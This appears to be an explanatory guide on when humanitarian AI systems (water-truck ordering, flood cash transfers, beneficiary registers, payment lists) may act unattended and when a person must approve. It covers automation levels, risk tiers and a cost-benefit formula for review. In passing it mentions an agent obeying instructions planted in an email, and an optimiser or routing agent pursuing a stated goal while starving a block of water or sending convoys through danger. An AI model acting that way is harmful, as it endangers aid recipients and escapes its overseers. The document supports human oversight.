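# Which Humanitarian AI Recommendations May Run Unattended and Which Need a Human Choice

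## What it means to let an aid system act on its own advice

Aid organisations use software that recommends how much water to truck to a camp, when to release money before a flood, or which households to help first. A recommendation has no effect until a person or another piece of software turns it into an order. Some systems can also issue the order themselves, and when one does so without a person deciding on that case, it is called unattended execution. Much of this software is called artificial intelligence, a term with no agreed definition. *Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024) uses the term broadly, for machines that do what would ordinarily take human or other biological brainpower, and its examples range from flood models to chatbots.

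In one invented case, a system works out each evening how many water trucks should go to each part of a settlement the next day. In a second invented case, a system uses river forecasts and can release money to households downstream before a flood reaches them. Aid workers call the second kind of help anticipatory action, meaning aid that arrives before a forecast disaster, under a plan and with money agreed beforehand. A June 2026 opinion article in The National mentions a real example from Bangladesh, where flood predictions triggered cash transfers to households before the water arrived.

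### From a reading to a delivery

Both systems run through the same five steps, and a person can step in at any of them.

| Step | Water trucks | Flood money | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tank levels, tap counts, population | Rainfall, river gauges | Correct a bad reading |
| Forecast | Tomorrow's demand | Chance that the river passes a danger level | Reject or adjust the estimate |
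| Recommendation | Six loads north, four south | Pay the agreed sum in three districts | Choose something else |
| Order | Message to the haulage contractor | Instruction to a bank or mobile-money firm | Hold it back |
| Delivery | Water in the tanks | Money in people's hands | Turn a truck round; recover a payment, if anyone can |

Intervening late is less useful than intervening early, though how much less depends on the case. A dispatcher can still radio a driver an hour after the order has gone out, but nobody can do much about cash that a family has already spent on moving its animals uphill. An officer who looks only at the order also can't tell if a gauge has stuck. The order is for six loads to the northern tanks, as on any other evening, so the officer has no reason to stop it.

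### Five arrangements

Who decides, and when, can follow one of five patterns.

- Advise only: the system produces a forecast or a recommendation and has no means of acting on it. A water engineer reads the suggested loads, then phones the contractor and orders what she thinks right.
- Human selection: a person chooses among several options, including doing nothing, with the reasons and consequences in view. A cash coordinator compares paying three districts tonight, paying the worst-placed one tonight, and waiting for the morning forecast.
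- Human approval: the system prepares one action, and a person says yes or no before it happens. The truck order appears on a duty officer's phone with two buttons under it.
- Act after a veto period: the system announces an action and carries it out once a set time has run, unless a person stops it. The truck order appears at eight in the evening and goes to the contractor at ten.
- Act and report: the system acts first and informs a person afterwards. A tank runs low overnight, one extra truck goes out, and the engineer finds the message at breakfast.

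Both of the last two are unattended execution. The veto period counts even though a person could have intervened, because the record looks the same whether the officer read the order and agreed with it or was asleep. A veto period is also of little use if it is too short. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* gives a military example, the Patriot air-defence missile, whose operators nominally had control but had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with confusing displays and too little training.

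"Advise only" is the safe end of the list for many purposes, but it still lets errors through. Nhando (2026), in *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, describes a case from state child protection in Victoria, Australia, where a caseworker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The software could not file anything, but the report contained inaccuracies that played down the risks to the child.

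These patterns descend from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an engineering study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms that set out ten levels of automation. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, paraphrase the lower levels: the human does everything; the computer offers options; the computer offers options and suggests one; the computer selects an action, which the human accepts or rejects. At the sixth level the human has a limited time to veto the action, at the seventh the computer acts and then informs the human, and at the tenth it acts without involving anyone. Human selection is based on the second and third levels, human approval on the fourth and fifth, and the two unattended arrangements on the sixth and seventh.

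A single ladder of autonomy cannot adequately describe a system that is highly automatic in one respect and not at all in another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), each with its own degree of automation. The flood system could gather and analyse information on its own, leave the selection entirely to a person, and then send the payments automatically. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a person who used to select an action may instead approve one the system has selected.

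Suppose the flood system proposes paying three districts tonight. The officer who must approve or reject the proposal checks whether the forecast is current, the sum is right and the districts match the plan. Even if all of this is in order, it might have been better to pay one district tonight and wait for a more certain forecast before paying the others. The officer never weighed that option because it was not on the screen. The software had already selected the plan, and the officer was only checking it for faults. Rejecting the proposal is also awkward, because nothing happens next unless the officer can quickly build an alternative alone. The officer is therefore under pressure to approve, even before automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) has any effect.

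Selection leaves the comparison to a person, which takes longer and requires someone who understands the consequences. The software still generates the options, and three versions of the same plan with slightly different sums do not amount to a choice. The list must therefore include doing nothing, and the person should be able to add an option. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what is going on when they have to take over.

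### Four kinds of system, which fail differently

The simplest kind of system follows a fixed rule, such as ordering a truck whenever a tank falls below 40%. Anyone can read the rule, and it works the same way every time. It fails in conditions its designer didn't anticipate. For example, if the tank leaks, the system will keep ordering trucks to refill it.

A predictive model learns patterns from past data and applies them to new data, so it fails when the new data are unlike the old. If a model is trained on data from a settlement that grows by a few families a week, and 3,000 people then arrive overnight from across a border, it will forecast too little water, and the forecast will look just like the earlier, correct ones.

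An optimiser searches for the plan that scores best on a stated goal within stated limits. It typically fails by meeting the goal as written when the goal leaves out something important. In an invented example, one 10,000-litre truck has eight working hours to supply two blocks of 1,000 people each. A round trip takes one hour to the near block and two hours to the far one. If the goal is to deliver as many litres as possible, the optimiser assigns all eight trips to the near block, which gets 80,000 litres, or 80 per person, while the far block gets none. If the plan must also provide at least 15 litres per person, the optimiser assigns two full trips to the far block and four to the near one. The total drops to 60,000 litres, but both blocks get water. A check of the arithmetic would have passed the first plan, because its calculations were correct.

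The fourth kind is the language-model agent, a program in which a model of the ChatGPT type reads text, decides on the next step and carries it out through other software, such as an ordering system or a payment service. Its errors are harder to list in advance. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a guide of May 2026 from an organisation that trains aid workers, warns of output that is plausible but factually wrong. When an agent has access to the ordering system, such an error can lead to a wrong order, not just the wrong answer a chatbot would give. For example, a contractor writes that he "can do 60 on Saturday", meaning cubic metres, and the agent books 60 trucks. An agent may also act on instructions that an outsider has planted in an email, which a fixed rule about tank levels cannot do.

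Real systems mix these. The water case might use a predictive model to forecast demand, an optimiser to plan the routes, a fixed rule to cap the total and an agent to write to the contractor. It therefore makes more sense to grant permission to act unattended for each step separately than for "the AI" as a whole.

### The four humanitarian principles

Aid work adds constraints that a delivery company does not have. Four principles govern it:

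- Humanity means that aid exists to relieve suffering wherever people suffer, and to protect life, health and dignity.
- Impartiality means that aid follows need alone, the most urgent first, whatever a person's nationality, race, sex, religion or politics.
- Neutrality means that aid organisations take no side in a war or in political, racial, religious or ideological disputes.
- Independence means that they keep their decisions separate from the political, economic and military aims of donors, governments and anyone else.

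The far block with no water is a breach of impartiality, even though nobody intended one and the optimiser followed its operators' instructions. The principle of humanity raises a different worry. Spencer cites an expert who thought that replacing human operators with virtual assistants neglects the human part of the response. That objection has some force when a frightened person needs to talk to someone, but very little when the task is scheduling trucks.

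### Less money, more AI, few policies

The pressure to automate comes largely from funding cuts, and the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity". The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) cites figures from ALNAP, a network that studies humanitarian performance, showing that international humanitarian assistance fell 11% in 2024, the largest cut on record, and that government funding could drop by 34 to 45% by the end of 2025. The National, citing the OECD, reports a 36% fall in official humanitarian aid in 2025, to $15 billion. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, puts the contraction at 25% since 2024. These figures all show steep declines, but they probably do not share a baseline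 or a definition, so they should not be combined into a single trend.

Nearly every article on the subject reports that 93% of aid workers have used AI and 22% have a policy. The figures come from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's survey of May and June 2025, run with the non-profit Data Friendly Space, which drew 2,539 respondents in 144 countries and territories. Seventy per cent used AI daily or weekly. The respondents came through the two organisations' own networks, and the research team expected them to be more digitally literate and more favourable to technology than aid workers at large. The 22% is the share of respondents who reported a formal policy, and many of them may work for the same few large agencies. The National and the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's own guide both misreport it as a share of employers, but the survey did not count employers.

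A follow-up survey in January 2026, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), had 1,729 self-selected respondents. Of these, 95.3% had used AI for work, 75.0% used it daily or weekly, and 23.3% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The gap between use and policy is widest in local organisations, where daily use is highest and only 13% reported a policy, compared with 31% in international NGOs and 39% in UN agencies.

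Very little humanitarian use of AI is probably unattended so far. Most survey respondents used AI to write, edit, research and translate, and fewer than 10% used it for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. The survey also found that 29.8% now use AI agents, which the briefing describes as technology that takes actions on behalf of users. But the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* calls the same tools "custom-built AI agents", which could include a chatbot that somebody has loaded with the office's guidelines, so the figure does not show that three in ten aid workers have software that can take actions such as ordering a truck.

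### The argument over wider use

Annan, who heads research and innovation at the International Rescue Committee, argues for going much further. Almost 260 million people need assistance, by her count, and the money to reach them is shrinking. She expects a tool for locating unvaccinated children to cut the cost per child by up to a quarter and to find 10 to 20% more children. The pilots that will test those estimates are about to start in Somalia.

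Before Signpost, a humanitarian information service, used an AI assistant with clients, its staff scored the assistant's answers for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Roughly one answer in four still failed, so Signpost required a person to approve every AI reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

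The article in The National doubts that there is much to gain. It notes that no algorithm makes a food ration or filters water, and estimates that current AI could replace about a tenth of human effort in aid. That estimate is better read as a guess, because it rests on a rough split between office work and physical work. The moral objection is stronger: people hold incompatible ideas of what "life-saving" means, and somebody has to take responsibility for choosing whom to serve. Yet the article finds the benefits of AI strongest in anticipatory action, so the sceptic and the enthusiast broadly agree about flood forecasts and disagree mainly about using AI to decide who gets help.

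Nhando's argument is about governance. She describes a cyberattack on the World Food Programme in early June 2026 that exposed the names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations of people in roughly 600,000 households in Gaza. As far as her account goes, no AI system caused the breach, so it is weak evidence about machines that act on their own, but it shows what is at stake in the records such machines would use. Her point that people who depend on aid cannot meaningfully refuse the way an agency handles their data applies more directly. Annan says much the same about their power to refuse a technology or contest its errors, but draws the opposite conclusion about how fast to move.

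The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's guide goes too far in holding that checking a finding always takes less time than acting on a flawed one would waste, because it ignores how often errors occur. If one truck recommendation in fifty is a single load too high, and the next day's tank reading corrects it, fifty evening checks by a water engineer may well cost more than the one wasted load. The guide is almost certainly right about a flood payment sent to the wrong district or a family struck off a food list.

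## Sorting actions by what happens if they are wrong

Mistakes by the same software can waste a truckload of supplies or remove a family from a food list. Before anyone decides what the software may do alone, someone has to list its actions one by one. An action here is any single change the system makes in the world or in a record that other people and programs rely on, such as sending a message, placing an order, moving money or altering an entry.

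In an invented programme, one system helps to run food and cash aid for 5,000 households. Its supplier would probably describe it as "distribution management", but it takes at least six different actions:

| Action | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Text households the date of the next distribution | People walk to the site for nothing, or miss the day |
| Reorder water-purification tablets when stock runs low | The store runs short or overflows |
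| Correct the spelling of a name | The card no longer matches the list at the gate |
| Set the ration from the number of people in a household | A family gets too little or too much for a month |
| Remove a household that looks like a duplicate | A real family gets nothing |
| Send the month's payment list to the bank | Money reaches the wrong people, all on one day |

Two changes can be treated as separate actions if mistakes in them would hurt different people or take different work to fix. This test is more reliable than menu labels, because software may list both correcting a name and removing a household as "update register". By this test, those two edits are separate actions, and so are raising a ration and lowering it.

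Splitting actions too finely can hide their combined effect. If a system may cut a ration by up to 1% a week, each cut looks trivial, but after ten weeks the household could be receiving almost a tenth less food. Repeated small actions therefore need a separate entry for their running total. The list of actions should also include scores, even when the system only stores them, because a score that ranks households by need affects who receives food once another step uses it to draw up the distribution list.

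### What to ask about each action

The next job is to work out how a mistake in each action would play out.

Severity is how badly a mistake could hurt a person, judged by a plausible bad outcome rather than the average one. A text with the wrong clinic hours sends somebody on a wasted walk. If a text naming a clinic for survivors of sexual violence goes to a phone that a woman shares with her husband, he could beat her. The software sends a text in both cases, so severity depends on the content and the recipient as well as the type of action.

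How reversible an action is depends on whether, and how soon, the person affected can return to where they were, rather than on whether staff can restore the database. Staff can restore a deleted household to the register in seconds, but they can't give the children back the meals they missed that month. If the system sends a list of names and shelter locations to the wrong ministry, nobody can take that knowledge back.

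Errors that stay hidden do more damage because the system keeps repeating them. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a collection of checklists for aid organisations, illustrates this with a tool that plans routes for field visits. A map update introduces wrong travel times, the schedules get steadily worse, teams reach fewer households, and nobody finds the cause for weeks. How soon people notice an error often depends on whether it provides too much or too little. A storekeeper can see surplus tarpaulins piling up, but nothing on a list shows that a family is missing.

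Software differs most from office staff in how many people the same error affects. A tired clerk who misreads one form harms one family, and other clerks mostly make different mistakes. A model that scores a type of household wrongly does so for every household of that type, at every site, on the same day. McElhinney and colleagues give another illustration, a vulnerability score that treats having a job and reporting few mobility problems as signs of lower need. The model has no variable for the costs of a disability or for reliance on daily care, so it underestimates the needs of disabled people who work. A reviewer who looks at these cases one at a time will probably find each of them reasonable.

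Who bears the error matters as much as its size. An agency would barely notice fifty dollars missing from its stock, but a household that lives on fifty dollars a month would lose a whole month's money. The agency also chose the software and can complain to the supplier, while the household had no say and may not know that software was involved.

Adding aid and withholding aid should usually be treated as separate actions, even if the software has a single "adjust" command. If a reception centre gets twenty blankets too many, it can store them, but if it gets twenty too few, people sleep cold. An organisation could reasonably let a system increase an allocation by itself and require a person to make any reduction. This difference disappears when the total is fixed, because every extra blanket for one centre is then taken from another.

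Harm from waiting, by contrast, counts in favour of letting the system act. If an upstream gauge gives a valley twenty minutes' notice of a flash flood, there is no time for an officer to wake up, read the data and approve the siren. If the alarm is false, residents lose a night's sleep and some of their trust in the next siren. A distribution list for an event three weeks away can wait two days for approval without harming anyone. Sorting by severity alone would wrongly require a person's approval for the siren.

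A difference between the setting and the test data affects the chance of an error more than the harm the error would do. A supplier may have measured a model's accuracy in the dry season, in one language, among people with registration papers, and that accuracy may not hold in other conditions. McElhinney and colleagues warn that sudden population movement can make proxies (indirect measures such as mobile phone data or satellite images) worthless and produce systematically wrong output "without visible system failure". For instance, a fall in phone traffic may normally mean that people have left a village, but during fighting it may only mean that somebody has cut power to the mast.

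Letting the worst answer on any of these points set an action's class is a better default than scoring each point from one to five and taking the average. With an average, an action that could get a driver killed but looks harmless on the other seven points would score 1.5, which sounds fairly safe. Harm from waiting needs separate treatment because it is a reason to decide faster or in advance, and seldom a reason to ignore everything else.

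### The SAFE AI tiers

Aid organisations can also start from the governance framework in *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). Under it, they put each use of AI in one of three tiers, and the tier determines how much preparation and checking that use requires. CDAC Network, an alliance for trustworthy information in crises, developed the framework with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, using British government money.

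| Tier | What belongs in it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Advisory output, easy to reverse, mainly internal, with no direct influence on decisions affecting people | Minimum safeguards and a short impact assessment; one to two days |
| 2, enhanced | Output that influences priorities, targeting or operations, with people still overseeing it | Full impact assessment, technical checks and some community involvement; one to two weeks |
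| 3, high-risk | Output that directly affects access to assistance, protection or information; public-facing or automated at scale; high cost of error | The same assessments, mandatory co-design with affected people, ongoing monitoring and probably outside specialists; no fixed time |

An organisation picks a provisional tier by looking at five factors:

- how much influence the system has over decisions affecting people
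- whether it faces the community or stays internal
- what its generated content could set off
- how much an error or a data leak could cost, especially if the system is autonomous
- how sensitive the setting is, for example because of conflict or displacement

If the organisation is unsure which tier applies, it uses the higher one. It must review the tier if the model, data or supplier changes, if somebody automates the output or puts it to a new use, if the setting becomes more dangerous, or if complaints come in. These details come from version 1.1, published in May 2026. McElhinney and colleagues replaced it with version 1.2 in August, and their web page, *SAFE AI Framework*, still describes three tiers.

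The higher-tier default is sensible because an organisation that wrongly puts a harmless tool in Tier 2 loses a week or two, while one that wrongly puts a targeting tool in Tier 1 may skip the checks that would have found the missing families. None of the five factors covers the harm from waiting. This omission matters little for the tiers, because the preparation happens before launch and does not delay individual sirens. It matters more for the separate rule on who makes the decision.

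That rule depends on the cost of error, which McElhinney and colleagues define as the human, financial, legal or other significant cost if an output is wrong. If the cost is low and the use is internal or back-office, staff may act on outputs with proportionate review instead of full expert oversight, but they must still make spot checks or review samples. If the cost is "anything other than low", the outputs are recommendations for a human expert to evaluate, not decisions. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the flood siren from sounding until an expert had checked the gauge.

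The wording also leaves a gap. A text reminding households of opening hours doesn't qualify for the lighter review because it goes to the public, but it doesn't fall under the stricter review either, because an error would do little harm. An organisation that applied the stricter review in every unclear case would need an expert to evaluate these reminders.

A larger difficulty is that SAFE AI classifies use cases, and one use case can contain many actions. The invented food and cash programme belongs in Tier 3 because it removes households and pays them, so its tablet orders fall in Tier 3 too. If the programme manager responds by having someone approve every action, that person will spend time on tablet orders that should go to removals. An action can just as easily end up in too low a tier. For example, an organisation registers a stock-ordering tool in Tier 1, and a year later someone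 switches on a feature that removes duplicate households. The duty to reassess covers that change, but only if whoever switched on the feature sees it as a change of use.

The companion tools partly address single actions. McElhinney and colleagues tell organisations to put hard constraints on which decisions an agent may take, and to stop Tier 2 agents from taking "consequential actions" without a review step. They do not list the consequential actions, and they leave performance thresholds based on how serious an error would be to a later phase of the project. Their advice on the lowest tier also contradicts itself. Under information reliability, they say a Tier 1 system "can act autonomously", and they recommend human oversight but do not require it. Under autonomy, they say a human must review every Tier 1 output before anyone acts on it, and agents need a Tier 2 or Tier 3 review first.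 A water engineer asking whether a routine order may go out overnight could find support for either answer.

Singapore's general guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents considers actions individually. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls for human approval at checkpoints "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions", and for regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The explainer *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* dates the launch to 22 January 2026, and the trade publication Fintech News Singapore gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action. This guidance is closer to what an aid organisation needs, but using irreversibility alone as the test would require approval for too many actions. Nobody can undo a food delivery once people have eaten the food, yet most food deliveries do not need a checkpoint.

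### When a review is worth its cost

For actions whose errors cost mainly money and time, a short calculation can settle whether review is worthwhile. Review here means human approval of a single action. The calculation needs seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong recommendation goes ahead
- r, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches
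- c, the cost of the reviewer's time
- d, the loss from the delay that the review causes
- f, the chance that the reviewer wrongly blocks a good recommendation
- M, the loss from blocking a good one

With no review, the expected loss per action is p·L. With review, the organisation pays c and d every time. Some errors still slip past the reviewer, at an expected loss of p·(1 − r)·L. The reviewer also stops some good actions, which adds (1 − p)·f·M. Subtracting the loss with review from the loss without it leaves p·r·L on one side, the value of the errors caught, and three kinds of cost on the other. Review is therefore worth having when

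p·r·L > c + d + (1 − p)·f·M

Of the eight criteria, severity, reversibility, the time until somebody notices the error and the number of people affected all go into L. Harm from waiting is d, and an unfamiliar setting raises p. The last two criteria, who bears the error and whether it withholds aid, determine whether an agency that estimates L from its own accounts will get it badly wrong.

Two invented cases show how the calculation works. In both, the system is wrong 2% of the time, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly blocks 1% of the good recommendations. The first case is a reorder of water-purification tablets for a store with several weeks' reserve. A wrong order costs $500 for a rush delivery, as does wrongly blocking a good one. The second is the monthly payment list. A wrong list costs $200,000 in misdirected money and repair work, and wrongly blocking a good one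 costs $20,000, because families borrow while they wait and staff must organise a second payment day.

| | Tablet reorder | Payment list |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error (L) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Reviewer's time (c) | $8 | $150 |
| Loss from delay (d) | $5 | $500 |
| Loss from blocking a good action (M) | $500 | $20,000 |
| Value of errors caught, p·r·L | $6 | $2,400 |
| Cost of review, c + d + (1 − p)·f·M | $17.90 | $846 |
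| Result | No review | Review |

Reviewing the tablet order would lose the organisation $11.90 each time, while reviewing the payment list saves it $1,554. The error rate and the reviewer are the same in both cases. The results differ only because a wrong payment list costs 400 times as much as a wrong tablet order, but reviewing it costs less than 50 times as much. Review does not make the payment list safe, because the reviewer still misses 40% of errors, leaving an expected loss of $1,600 a month.

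Solving the same inequality for p gives the break-even error rate, (c + d + f·M) / (r·L + f·M), which is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer. For the tablets it is about 5.9%, so review is worthwhile only if the system gets more than about one order in seventeen wrong. For the payment list it is about 0.7%.

The idea has a well-known ancestor. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied machines that read characters and may decline to classify an unclear one. Suppose that a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs t. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject whenever the chance that the machine's best guess is wrong exceeds t. With a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and blocks nothing good, the review test reduces to Chow's rule, and t is (c + d) divided by L. That would put the thresholds at 2.6% for the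 tablets and about 0.3% for the payment list. The imperfect reviewer more than doubles both. (Forecasters have a close relative of this test, the cost-loss rule, for deciding when a forecast justifies acting.)

In Chow's version, unlike the two examples, the decision to reject depends on the case at hand. Suppose that a year brings 1,000 tablet orders with an average error rate of 2%. Reviewing them all would lose $11,900. But suppose 100 of those orders come from stores with unusual stock movements, and 12% of the 100 are wrong. Reviewing only those 100 catches errors worth $36 per order at a cost of $17.40 per order, for a gain of $1,860 over the year. It may therefore be right to let most cases of one type of action run unattended and require human approval for the rest.

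This works only if the system can identify doubtful cases. Software that reports 98% confidence is not necessarily right 98% of the time, and its reported confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar settings. It is often safer to choose cases for human review using a warning sign that doesn't depend on that confidence, such as an order twice the size of any in the past year.

### Where the calculation misleads

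The 2% in both examples is invented, and a real organisation would have to find its own figure. If somebody checks n cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3 divided by n (the usual 95% rule of thumb). Showing that the tablet orders are below their break-even rate of 5.9% therefore takes about 50 clean orders, which a busy programme processes in weeks. Showing the same for the payment list, at 0.7%, takes about 420 clean lists, or 35 years at one list a month. It is often impossible to demonstrate a low error rate for the actions that most need one. The count of mistakes may also be too low, since a household that the system left out has no card to complain with and may never appear in the figures.

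The tablet calculation underestimates the cost of errors that many sites share, because it assumes that a store that runs short can get a rush delivery. This is true if one store in forty has a bad order. But if an update makes the software confuse packs with single tablets, all forty stores run short in the same week, the supplier can't fill the rush orders, and each store loses perhaps $5,000 instead of $500. If this kind of fault occurs in 2% of ordering rounds, the total loss in each of those rounds is about $200,000, compared with $500 when only one store has a bad order.

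The remedy is to treat the whole round as one action. Suppose comparing the round's total with last month's takes $50 worth of someone's time, and the delay costs $5 per store. If a wrongly blocked round costs $20,000 before staff release it, the check has an expected cost of $446. With the same 60% catch rate, it prevents an expected loss of $2,400. Checking the round once is therefore worthwhile, though checking the forty orders separately still is not.

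This calculation is even less reliable for rare catastrophes. McElhinney and colleagues imagine an agent that reassigns convoy routes to "maximize delivery efficiency" and sends the trucks through insecure areas. Suppose an attack on a convoy counts as a loss of $10 million and reviewing a route costs $50. If the system picks a deadly route one time in a million, a reviewer who catches 60% of them is worth $6 per convoy. If it does so one time in 10,000, the reviewer is worth $600. Review is worth its cost only at the higher rate, and it would take some 30,000 safe trips to rule that rate out. Until then, whoever guesses the rate is in effect deciding whether to review. Averages are also the wrong guide to a loss that an organisation can't absorb. If an agency loses access to a region after an attack, saving money on route planning elsewhere does not restore it.

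Another objection to the $10 million figure is that part of it stands for people's lives. Including a death in L means choosing a dollar value for it, and that choice can determine the result. One common method bases the value on what people would pay to reduce a risk to themselves, and people with very little money would pay very little. An agency that used such figures would check its systems less carefully in poorer places, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that aid should depend on need alone. Leaving deaths out is no better, because it values them at zero.

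A related and probably more common mistake is to calculate L from the agency's budget alone. When a system wrongly removes a family from a food list, the agency saves the money it would have spent on the ration. L would then be negative, and under the formula the agency would spend nothing on a reviewer. L has to include what the family loses, whoever ends up bearing it.

The catch rate assumed for reviewers also deserves suspicion. If the person who checks the payment list is rushed and catches only 10% of the errors, review prevents $400 of expected loss and costs $846. The formula would then send the list to the bank unattended, as it would for any catch rate below about 21%. The list is no safer in this case. This particular review is just not worth its cost, but a manager could read the result as permission to automate. An organisation that gives its reviewers less time each year could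 therefore produce the evidence for removing them.

The formula compares only unattended execution and the existing review. An organisation could also improve the review (evidence on human sign-off is needed to judge how many errors real reviewers catch), split the list into smaller batches so that each error does less harm, or go back to drawing up the list by hand. It should compare these options before it accepts a result that depends on a low r.

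### Actions that need a rule first

Some actions therefore need a fixed rule that applies before anyone does the sum. Most of these rules give the decision to a person:

- when a plausible mistake could kill or injure someone or expose them to violence, as with convoy routes, or with names and locations that leave the organisation
- when the system would refuse, stop or reduce aid to a household that staff could name
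- when the total across all sites could exceed what the organisation is able to make good, even if each single action is small
- when the setting differs from the one in which somebody tested the system, until there is a record of checked cases from the new setting

If waiting could kill people and a false alarm would do only mild harm, the system should sound the alarm without waiting for human approval. A flood siren meets both conditions. An order to evacuate a hospital fails the second, because moving patients on a false alarm can kill some of them. People still decide when the siren should sound, but they do so beforehand, when they set the water level that triggers it and test the equipment.

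In some cases no reviewer is an adequate safeguard, and the organisation should not use the system at all. McElhinney and colleagues list six conditions under which organisations should pause, redesign or stop if they can't fix the problem. Two are clear enough to apply as written: affected people have no accessible way to challenge an error, or nobody can say who is responsible for the decisions. A third needs interpretation. It covers systems that significantly affect people with limited ability to refuse or opt out, which describes nearly everyone who depends on aid. Read literally, it would rule out most uses of AI in targeting and many in supply. It makes more sense as a requirement for some other protection where people can't refuse, such as a person who can restore aid the same day.

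Fixed rules will sometimes require a person to make a decision that the software would have made just as well, and the delay will occasionally hurt someone. This is a reason to keep the list short and to record why each rule is on it, so that staff can remove a rule if the reason no longer holds. The calculation then covers only tablet orders, vehicle schedules, reminder texts and similar actions, whose errors mostly cost the agency money and are discovered within days.

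## Setting water delivery quantities and other routine supply orders

A daily water order is mostly multiplication. The planner multiplies the number of people by the litres each should get, allows for leaks and spills, adds any reserve the tanks should still hold at the end of the day, subtracts the water already in them, and divides by what one truck carries. With P people at q litres each, a share w that leaks or spills, a reserve R, a stock S and trucks of capacity C, the order is

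loads = (P·q / (1 − w) + R − S) / C, rounded up

A hypothetical settlement of 20,000 people, using 15 litres each a day, needs 300 cubic metres of water daily, or 30 truckloads of 10 cubic metres. This assumes no leaks, no reserve and tanks that are empty every evening. If a tenth of the water leaks, the settlement needs 34 loads. If nothing leaks and 20 cubic metres remain from the day before, it needs 28. The settlement has five tanks of 60 cubic metres, each serving 4,000 people, and trucks fill them before the taps open. The contractor can make at most 36 trips a day.

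A predictive model could improve some of the inputs, for instance by forecasting higher demand in a heatwave, but a fixed formula should calculate the quantity. Millennium Water Alliance's *Tools, Trade-offs, & Takeaways*, slides from an April 2026 webinar, includes an example. The Water Project, a charity that maintains wells in Africa, needed a calculator to convert a well's measurements into grams of chlorine powder. A language model wrote the code, and staff checked every formula against hand calculations. The calculator now gives the same dose every time for the same measurements, which would not be guaranteed if technicians asked a chatbot.

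### What 15 litres covers

The 15 litres comes from Sphere (2018), the fourth edition of a handbook of minimum standards that NGOs, UN agencies and governments use to plan aid. Sphere still lists that edition as the latest. It breaks basic needs down like this:

| Use | Litres per person per day |
|---|---|
| Drinking and water in food | 2.5–3 |
| Hygiene | 2–6 |
| Cooking | 3–6 |
| Total | 7.5–15 |

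Sphere calls 15 litres an established minimum and "never a 'maximum'". In the acute phase of a drought, 7.5 litres may be appropriate for a short time, while people in a middle-income city may need at least 50 to maintain their health and dignity. UNICEF's *Core Commitments for Children* starts from a survival level of 7.5 litres and rises to at least 15. A draft from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR, 2015) set more than 15 litres for emergencies and more than 20 afterwards.

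Setting q means deciding how much hardship is acceptable, so a person should do it. If software could lower q from 15 to 7.5, it could report a severe shortage as a day when every site met its target.

Needs also vary widely around the average. According to Sphere, people with incontinence and their carers each need five times as much water as others, and clinics, schools and livestock need their own allowances. The number of taps can also limit how much water people collect. Sphere's limit of 250 people per tap assumes a flow of 7.5 litres a minute for about eight hours a day. Even if the tap ran continuously for those eight hours, each person would get only 14.4 litres, so a settlement that meets the tap standard exactly can still fall slightly short on quantity.

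### Tank sensors

UNHCR's *Leveraging technology to ensure water provision in refugee camps* (2020) describes ultrasonic level sensors inside delivery trucks and fixed tanks in Uganda. The sensors send their readings by low-power radio to a gateway, which forwards them over the internet. Ben Harvey, a UNHCR water consultant, told Smart Water Magazine that readings had reached a gateway more than 25 km away. The Things Network's *GreenCityzen and the United Nations secure water delivery in African refugee camps*, a supplier's account, mentions 300 sensors and seven gateways.

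*UNHCR*, published by Kerlink, which made the gateways, reports that the operation served up to 470,000 refugees and used about 630 rented tankers to deliver up to 6,387 cubic metres of water a day. If those peaks coincided, which they may not have, the average was 13.6 litres per refugee per day.

UNHCR wanted the sensors largely to check that it was getting the water it paid for. In UNHCR's account, a staff member calls trucked water expensive and "notoriously difficult to monitor". RFID Journal's *IoT Helps U.N. Refugee Program Track Water Volume, Safety* explains that the readings let staff compare the volume delivered with the volume invoiced. Managers also see tank levels in real time and receive alerts. UNHCR reported using the system in camps in five countries. These accounts describe a system that informs human decisions, so it is "advise only" in the terms used earlier. Using the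 readings to place orders automatically would be technically easy, but a faulty reading would then change how much water people get.

### Chlorine targets

Families need safe water as well as enough of it, and clean water from a tap can pick up germs in a jerrycan. Chlorine left over from treatment generally protects the water as long as at least 0.2 milligrams per litre remain. Sphere's target at the tap is 0.2 to 0.5 milligrams per litre, which comes from piped systems in cities, where people drink straight from the tap. Families in camps store water for many hours while the chlorine decays. In southern Gaza, a study supported by the Dahdaleh Institute (2025) at York University in Toronto found that more than 85% of households were consuming water with too little chlorine.

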